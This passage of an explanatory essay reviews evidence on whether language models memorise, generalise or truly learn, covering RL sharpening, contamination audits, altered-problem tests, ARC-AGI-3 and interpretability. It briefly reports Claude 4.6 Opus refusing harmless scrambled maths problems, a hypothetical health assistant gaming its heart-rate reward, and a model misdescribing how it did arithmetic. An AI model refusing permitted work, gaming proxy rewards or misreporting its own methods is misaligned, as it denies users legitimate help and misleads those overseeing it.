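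This may explain the third model's failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000 players. In positions common enough to measure, the stronger group's moves were indeed less varied. Zhang and colleagues write that their results offer no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of a human expert.

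They also proved that an imitator can beat its teachers when each is good at a different kind of position. A language model is closer to this case, because its training text comes from pharmacists, plumbers and tax lawyers. It can know more than any one of its teachers even if at least one of them already knew each thing it knows. Combining what they knew can still lead to a discovery. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a connection between research on fish oil and research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although the two groups did not cite each other, and he proposed fish oil as a treatment. The chess experiment is not evidence that a model can draw such connections, because lowering the temperature does not make it do so.

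### How a model learns from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards resembles AlphaZero's training more closely, because the model produces its own attempts and a program scores them. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt then receives an advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability:

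advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If one of 16 attempts is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct attempt has an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 16 attempts in 99.8% of groups.

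AlphaZero did not have this difficulty because its opponent was always about as strong as itself, so its games kept producing winners and losers at every level. Its search also gave the network better moves to learn from. A language model in ordinary training of this kind works on a fixed set of problems, without such a search.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two further differences from AlphaGo Zero. First, a language model has far more possible sequences of actions. A Go game of 150 moves with 250 choices each could go in about 10³⁶⁰ ways, whereas a 1,000-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 could go in about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰. Second, a language model has to start from pretraining. According to the paper, pretraining makes success possible, but most attempts that stray far from it are nonsense and score zero,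 so training may keep the model close to where it began.

### Pass@k and the sharpening dispute

To find out whether training gives a model new abilities, Yue and colleagues compared it with its base model, the version from before reinforcement learning. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

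pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost certainly fail on a single try, but with 256 tries it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once. Training could therefore make a model look far more capable by raising the probability of answers it could already produce.

An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve on a single try and get worse over many.

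| Model | Success per try, easier problem | Success per try, harder problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.01% | 45.0% | 51.3% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

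| Training steps | Test problems solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a 30-question competition for American school students, the base model solved 23 problems in at least one of its many attempts. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that such training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but does not add new ones, an effect often called sharpening. This finding supports the comment under Piper's article in The Argument that nearly all the information is already in the pretrained model.

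One reason for caution is that a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit a given answer within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, so guessing does not explain most of its successes. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because an answer has to pass a whole set of tests.

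Their general claim that base models do better when given many tries is also slightly stronger than their figures support. They compared six reinforcement learning methods on a standard set of 500 problems, and after 256 tries all six trained models scored higher than the base model, by at most 1.2 percentage points. Those figures show that training added little, but they don't show that it reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

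In another of their comparisons, a model that imitated worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved clearly more problems than its base model at every k. Imitation extended what a model could do here, while trial and error did not, which reverses the contrast people usually draw between AlphaZero and parrots.

### How much "already in the base model" explains

The way a network calculates probabilities gives every possible token, and therefore every finite text, a probability above zero. So "the base model could already produce it" is literally true of any proof that anyone will ever write, just as any text is a remix if the pieces are single tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and their argument relies on base models having succeeded within a realistic number of tries, such as 128 or 1,024.

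If a system learns only when training lets it produce something it had no chance of producing before, then AlphaZero learned nothing either. Its untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so it could already have played its best games against Stockfish. But with about 35 legal moves per turn, its chance of playing a particular sequence of 40 moves was around 1 in 10⁶². The change from there to regular wins is too large to call mere sharpening. A rise in success rate from 1% to 90% is a much smaller change, but a student who made it would also have learned something. It is more useful to ask how improbable a solution can be at the start and still become reliable through training.

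### ProRL and later replies

Researchers at the chip company Nvidia answered the sceptics in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that it solved problems its starting model could not, however many tries they gave it.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then repeated the comparison with up to 16,384 tries per problem. Several members of the team had co-written the ProRL paper. On one hard type of puzzle, colouring graphs, ProRL gave a correct answer on the first try 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model, but with 2,048 tries both solved every puzzle. Across 3,404 questions, a second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved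 at least once.

Some of these differences must be due to luck, since a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a question on each try may or may not solve it. But luck alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, so the imbalance is good evidence that ProRL lost more than it gained. The 48 gains still count against the claim that reinforcement learning never extends what a model can solve. On three kinds of puzzle, ProRL's first version kept its lead up to the largest number of tries.

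Standard mathematics problems are a poor place to look for large gains, because pretraining covers them so well. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used *Manufactoria*, a 2010 video game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have been in the model's training data. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept any tape that contains a certain pattern of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 of its tries at every test puzzle.

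Training achieved nothing when a perfect factory scored 1 and anything else scored 0, because no attempt was ever perfect. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test tape that a factory handled correctly. The partial credit stopped helping after about 100 steps, so they went back to the all-or-nothing score. For around 450 more steps, the model built a perfect factory less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate suddenly rose, much as in the modulo 113 experiment, and it ended up solving all the test puzzles.

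This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can give a language model a skill it did not previously have in any practical sense. People supplied the puzzles and decided what deserved partial credit, but did not supply a solution. Sun and colleagues also tested how far trained skills carry over, using Boden's types of creativity and a different set of tasks, in which models write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The trained models coped with harder versions of familiar tasks and with new combinations, but did badly when a task needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

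Sharpening the skills a model already has may give it new abilities, because it can combine those skills. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about six times in a million, so even 256 tries will almost always fail. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the long problem about 35% of the time, although it has learned no new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, that improving the parts creates abilities the base model lacked. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found some support in a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and with new arrangements of operations.

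It is less certain whether a model can learn to combine skills without being shown how. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part problems. Without those examples it did not improve, even though it had the separate skills.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible way to reconcile most of these results. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added abilities only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Yue and colleagues tested mostly well-covered tasks, and Sun and colleagues used partial credit to bring an impossible task within reach. In a smaller test, which cost about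 three dollars, *What Broke & Why* reports that a base model overtook its reinforcement-trained version when each had 64 tries at a problem. It calls this result decisive, but the test used one model and one set of mathematics problems, so it can't rule out gains under other conditions.

### AlphaProof and the "era of experience"

AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, was pretrained like a language model and then learned from practice like AlphaZero. It works in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. DeepMind first trained its network on code and mathematical text, then on proof steps that people had written in Lean. Another language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these with a tree search, and learned from every proof that Lean accepted.

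At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth, and the combined score was enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, which worked for days, while contestants have nine hours.

AlphaProof had far more human help than AlphaZero, including human proofs and human problems. But no one gave it the proofs it found during training, and its score was as exact as the result of a chess game. It is therefore the best counterexample to the claim that AlphaZero's method works only in board games. It doesn't show that the method works in subjects where no program can check whether an answer is right.

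In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that imitation alone cannot take AI beyond human knowledge. They think future systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, as AlphaZero did. They write that a system trained only on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have had to test its predictions against the world to find out that this was wrong. They propose basing a system's score on measurements, such as a user's heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a language tutor.

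This is a proposal rather than a result. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours, while a clinical trial can take years. A measurement can also be a poor stand-in for what people want. For example, a health assistant could lower someone's heart rate by discouraging exercise. Yue and colleagues still think longer interaction with an environment might let language models get past the limits found in their study.

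### Open problems in mathematics

A language model that solves an open problem has produced something that was not in its training data. Claims that models had solved such problems became more common in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and credited its discovery to work with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

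The mathematician Terence Tao warned that announcements like these are not controlled experiments. Companies publish successes and not failures, often leave out the cost, and rarely show how much experts guided the system or how much of the solution was already in print. For example, an earlier AI search covered 700 Erdős problems, which are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom's website had listed all 700 as open, but according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), some of the 13 successes were existing solutions that the AI had found in the literature.

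In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to meet most of Tao's objections. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered hardest and most interesting from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none. Tom Adamczewski works for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and OpenAI has funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests (*Calabi-Yau at 50*, 2026).

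Each model received the exact statement of the conjecture, Lean and its library of known mathematics, other mathematical software, and 476,000 research papers dated up to 2022. It also had whatever it had learned in training. It had no internet access or human guidance, and no one knew of a solution.

One of the two solutions was not what the people who posed the problem had expected. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and colouring it means giving different colours to any two points that share a line. Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite graphs in which every finite part would need only two colours after the removal of very few lines. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of removed lines grew with the size of the part. GPT-6 Astra proved that if the number grows slowly enough, three colours always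 suffice. A system that only repeated what mathematicians had written about this problem would have been more likely to give the answer Erdős and his colleagues expected.

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, and these settled three more conjectures. Over all its attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One of the three was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that no such fraction exists. It failed on another 56 conjectures after two to five attempts at each.

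These results refute any informative version of the claim that a language model's output contains nothing beyond its training data. They don't show how original the ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that experts have only begun to study these proofs. Human mathematicians also publish such combinations as discoveries. The test doesn't show which stage of training was responsible, so it can't settle the dispute about sharpening. People also chose the questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

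### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with an announcement called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with formal proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI says the results without a formal proof could contain errors. The collection includes a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

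One day after publication, mathematicians still have to check the manuscripts that have no Lean proofs. A Lean proof is much stronger evidence than a manuscript alone, but it guarantees only the statement written in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, as Bloom did for the conjectures whose Lean statements he and Adamczewski had produced.

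Even if the proofs are correct, Tao's other questions remain. Readers can infer little about the model's ability from the total of 722 unless they know how many problems it attempted and what help it had. Each result must also be compared with the existing literature, since a correct proof may be a small variation on a published one. If even a few dozen of the manuscripts turn out to be correct, new and free of human hints, they will be stronger evidence than the Erdős test because there are more of them.

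### The disputed enzyme discovery

In the experimental sciences, it is hardest to establish what information a system was given. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen disputed how much of the discovery was Claude's. In The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group says it had studied the enzyme system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

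The enzyme system may be real and important whichever account is right. If the Copenhagen findings already contained the main idea, and Claude had them when it did the work, then it passed on a discovery that people had made. If they contained only background, Claude may have made a real contribution, as a colleague might after reading a draft. A complete record of what the researchers told Claude, and what else it had available at the time, would do much to settle which happened. The Erdős test had such a record because Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the models' materials in advance.

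## Tests that tell memorising, generalising and learning apart

The dispute over the enzyme system would be easier to settle if everyone knew what information Claude had. The same is true of most answers from a language model, so researchers have designed tests that a system should not be able to pass by recall alone. To judge such a test, it helps to imagine three systems taking it, though real systems are mixtures of the three. A memoriser gives back stored examples. A generaliser has rules that also work for new cases of a familiar kind. A learner in the stricter sense can work out a rule for an unfamiliar kind of case, from a little experience or by reasoning.

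### Fresh questions and contamination audits

The simplest test uses questions written after training ended. A memoriser fails, while a generaliser and a stricter learner both pass if the questions are of a familiar kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular collection of about 8,500 school maths problems. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The best models scored about the same on both.

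Competitions supply fresh questions every year. Benjamin Skuse's *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away* reports that in 2025 models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under contest conditions, enough for a gold medal. The conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's test were fresher still, because nobody knew the answers. But a model may be able to answer a new question that closely resembles an old one mostly by recall. New questions may also be harder than the old ones, and the resulting drop in the score can be mistaken for evidence of memorising.

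A contamination audit looks for signs that a model was trained on the test used to measure it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 500 programming tasks that companies had used for over a year to advertise their models. In each task, the model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests.

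In one task, the hidden tests required a setting named "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written working mentioned that the project had added such a setting around version 4.1. A good programmer who had never seen the project would fail, because thinking harder about the fault would not reveal the name. The task therefore rewards memorisation, which is the reverse of what the test was for. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

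OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 could see the fixes and might have revealed them, a second model checked for leaks. The results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much of the models' scores came from recall.

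In the same audit, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them, such as hidden tests that reject correct fixes. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole set, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so the last few points were a poor measure of programming ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which its audit had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

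### Changing the rules of a familiar task

A researcher can also keep a familiar task and change its rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked four language models to add two-digit numbers in unusual bases. In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. Base 9 carries at nine instead of ten, so 7 + 2 gives a last digit of 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, and the answer is 100. Someone who understands carrying only has to change the number at which it happens, whereas a memoriser that has stored ordinary sums answers 89.

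The table gives GPT-4's accuracy.

| Base | Answering directly | Working step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 had mostly understood the instruction. When Wu and colleagues asked it for the next number after a given one, it was right at least 90% of the time in every base. At the task itself, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer in text, as one would expect if it relied partly on memory. But a pure memoriser could not have reached 38.6% in base 9, let alone 88.4% after 16 examples. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist in the model.

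Wu and colleagues found similar drops in ten other tasks. In one, GPT-4 wrote programs in an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. On problems where this matters, its success rate was 40.5%, compared with 82.5% in ordinary Python. Wu and colleagues admitted that an unfamiliar version of a task may be harder for anyone. They thought people would also make mistakes at first but would get it right with enough time.

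*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that these tasks only require a model to apply a change that the question states. Saying what would have happened is harder when part of the situation is unstated. Suppose Ann has 20 eggs, in three full boxes of six and some loose. To find how many she would have if each box held eight, a model must first work out that two eggs are loose, which gives 26. GPT-4o (2024) solved 93.1% of school problems with a stated change but only 68.6% of those that also required working out an unstated fact first.

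### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. A model that generalises should do equally well on all of them. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

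In a second test, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to each problem that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Such clauses reduced scores by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

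The evidence from changed numbers is weaker than it looked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models and allowed for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models' scores changed by more than chance would easily explain. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. After Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the effect was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight. If the original numbers were easier, that would also explain why so many models scored higher on them, since all 25 faced the same questions.

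The other 12 models in the new study may also have been affected. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so a real drop of two or three points could easily go undetected. For two models, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was patterns learned from the training data. They tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and they did not repeat the test with irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops.

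### Altered problems in 2026

Newer models have done much better on some tests of this kind. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from 2024 and 2025 competitions for American school students and altered the text in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together word by word, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. They did not change the mathematics or the answers, and they told the models how to undo each alteration.

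GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Models with downloadable parameters lost far more, up to about half. A person with pencil and paper could undo any of these changes, so the large losses show a real weakness, though not necessarily in mathematics. Language models process text as tokens rather than letters, and some changes break words into separate letters. Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

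Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it treat scrambled text as an attempt to trick it. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that Claude had memorised the problems.

The test could also overstate how well a model reasons, because the problems were public and their answers stayed the same. A model that unscrambled a few phrases could recognise the problem and recall the answer. GPT-5.4's small loss is therefore good evidence that it copes with strange text, but weaker evidence that it worked out the mathematics.

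One remedy is to reverse a problem. In the pizza problem, the solver gets the sizes of some pizzas and must work out how many slices a man eats, which is 48. In the reversed problem, the solver gets the 48 and must work out how many slices a large pizza has. A model that recognises the story and answers from memory gives 48 again. *ReverseMath* (2026) argues for pairs of problems that share a situation but have different unknowns, because memorising and reasoning can coexist in a model and the final answer alone does not show which produced it.

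### Combinations too numerous to have been seen

Researchers can also test a model with a new question drawn from a set so large that the training text is unlikely to contain it. *Skill-Mix* (2023), by Yu, Kaur, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, lists 101 language skills and 100 topics. The skills include metaphor and the red herring, an irrelevant point that distracts from a question. A program picks some skills and a topic at random, and the model has to write a few sentences on the topic that show all the skills. When the topic was duelling and the skills included metaphor and everyday physics, GPT-4 wrote a boast in which a swordsman's victory was as certain as an object's fall to the ground.

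With 100 skills taken five at a time, the number of sets is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

and 100 topics raise the number of cases to about 7.5 billion. By itself, that number proves little. Yu and colleagues put the size of a large public collection of training text at up to 50 billion sentences, which is enough to include every case several times over.

What matters is how rarely the skills occur together. After removing the 17 commonest skills, Yu and colleagues estimated that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills occur independently, the expected number of passages with five particular skills and a particular topic is

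0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

So the training text contains at most about 7% of the possible cases. GPT-4 succeeded in 12% of cases, which means that at least two fifths of its successes were on combinations it had not seen. With six skills, the training text contains at most 0.1% of the cases and GPT-4 succeeded in 8%, so nearly all of those successes must have been on new combinations.

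The calculation depends on the size of GPT-4's training data, which is secret. If the data were ten times as large as the public collection, the result for five skills would no longer count as evidence, though the result for six still would. The calculation also assumes that skills occur independently, but a writer who uses one rhetorical device often uses another, and Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs. Clustering could explain the result for six skills if passages with all six were about 80 times as common as independence implies. That is a comfortable margin, though that much clustering is conceivable.

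The 8% also probably represents only about three successes. Yu and colleagues drew 100 random cases for each number of skills, and only about a third of random six-skill sets contain none of the 17 common skills. GPT-4 had three tries at each case and also marked the answers. Yu and colleagues saw signs that models mark their own family generously, although human markers disagreed with each other even more than GPT-4 differed from their average.

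A generaliser would pass this test, but a memoriser would pass only by luck. The test can't show learning in a stricter sense, because the skills are familiar and the prompt defines them. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) goes a little further by training a small Llama model on texts that combined up to three skills. The model then got better at combining four and five, and at combining skills left out of this training. It had probably met all the skills in pretraining, so what it learned here was how to combine them.

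According to Skuse, Arora thinks people should have abandoned the stochastic parrot view when GPT-4 appeared. Skill-Mix gives him evidence against the claim that models only copy passages, but not against the claim that they lack communicative intent.

### Unfamiliar games and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test for the stricter kind of learning. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs it, and it is the third in a series of tests that began with Chollet's work on measuring intelligence. A system plays small games without instructions. It has to work out what its controls do and what counts as winning by trying things, then use what it has found on later levels. People solve all the games. Memorised answers are no help, and generalising from known games works only if the new game resembles them.

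When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score from a leading model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference came from the harness, the program that connects a model to the game. It passes on what happens, carries out the model's moves and decides how much of the earlier play stays in the model's input. The lower score came from a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike, and the higher one from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long record.

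GPT-6 Astra had the same training in both cases, so the extra 37 points can't come from anything it learned beforehand. The most likely explanation is memory. Discovering on the first level that blue tiles are deadly doesn't help a player who has forgotten it by the third. A person can remember the discovery, but a model with fixed weights can keep it only in its input. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models, and the ARC Prize Foundation treats it that way. The 99.9% score is more relevant to whether any machine can learn these games. Both scores measure the model and its harness together, because a model can't play without some harness.

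The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months has two possible explanations. Models may have become better at exploring. Developers may also have trained them on many games of the same style, which would make the hidden games new cases of a familiar kind. In that case, the test would measure generalising rather than learning in the stricter sense. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and companies rarely publish what they trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

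### Tracing answers to the training data

Where researchers can search the training data, they can ask which documents an answer depends on. Feldman's method of retraining without an example is too expensive for large models, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

influence ≈ gₐ · H⁻¹ · g_d

Here gₐ lists how fast the loss on the answer changes with each parameter, and g_d lists the same rates for the loss on a training document. H describes how the slopes of the training loss change as the parameters change, and corrects for parameters that are easier or harder to move. A positive result means more training on the document would make the answer more probable.

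This example uses a network with two parameters and leaves out H. The loss on an answer changes at a rate of 2 with the first parameter and 1 with the second. For one document, the loss changes at rates of 1 and 1, so the document's influence on the answer is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. For another, the rates are −1 and 1, so its influence is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1. Training on the first document makes the answer more probable, and training on the second makes it slightly less probable.

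Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two language models and a sample of five million pretraining documents. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, but for simple mathematical problems they almost never did. The documents for these problems tended to show how to solve that type of problem, in words or program code, and the same documents influenced the models' answers to problems of the same type with different numbers.

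This is the pattern of a memoriser for facts and of a generaliser for mathematics. A learner in the stricter sense would solve problems for which no document shows the method, and Ruis and colleagues did not find that. Their result partly supports both sides of the dispute, because the models did not look up the answers but used procedures that people had written down. However, influence functions are approximations, and five million documents are a small part of a modern training set, so an answer may have been in the rest.

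The Allen Institute for AI publishes the complete training data of its OLMo models. Its OLMoTrace tool searches these trillions of tokens within seconds for passages that match a model's output word for word. A long match is a good reason to suspect recall, but a short one may be a stock phrase, and a paraphrase produces no match. The tool also can't show that a matching document caused the output. Influence functions estimate such causes, but they are practical only for a sample of the data.

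### Othello-GPT and the board inside the network

Another kind of test examines how the network gets its answer. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any of the opponent's discs they trap in a line. The network, Othello-GPT, was given each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict moves, and 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal.

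To rule out memorising, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible first moves and trained another network without any game that began with it. This removed about a quarter of all possible games. On a test that included the missing games, the network still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

Probes could read the state of the board from the network's activity with an error of under 2%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. But a network may carry information it doesn't use, as AlphaZero did with Stockfish's score for imbalance. To test whether this network used its board information, Li and colleagues changed the activity until the probe read a disc as the other colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions mostly fitted the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position, so the internal board does affect the output.

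Critics have asked whether this amounts to a model of the game. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the network's units and found many that act like local rules. One might update a square whenever a disc lands on a certain nearby square and the squares between them are occupied. Many such rules together can track the board almost perfectly without including the general rule for turning discs over.

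The difference matters in unusual situations. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on the turns that taxis take through New York. The networks nearly always gave valid routes, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the predictions included streets that could not exist. When the researchers forced a detour at 1% of the turns, the share of valid routes fell to about two thirds, whereas someone who knew the street map would have found another route.

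In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The network had generalised to new orbits without finding the law that produces them.

"Loose heuristics" and "world model" are the ends of a scale. Othello-GPT's local rules cover nearly every position, which no stored list of games could do. But rules that work only where the training data had many examples will fail elsewhere, and a high score on ordinary cases does not reveal this. Othello-GPT also does not show that a chatbot can keep track of a game it has mostly read about. In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) tested general language models on 3,500 chess questions and found persistent weaknesses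 at every level, from basic rules such as which moves are legal to judging which side is better.

### Planning ahead in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used similar methods to examine a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, it already had patterns of activity that stand for "rabbit" and "habit", and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green".

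The model therefore chose a target several words ahead and shaped the words before it to fit. This is hard to reconcile with the description of a system that joins each word to the last according to how often they occur together. The model may still have learned from human poems that rhymes need preparing. That would be generalising, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model discovered something new.

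The same study shows that a model's description of its own method can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it didn't describe this method, which was its own, but gave the schoolbook explanation of carrying the one, which came from human text. The researchers reported that their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are not a random sample of what goes on inside the network. The technique also relies on a simplified copy of the network.

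### Odd strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

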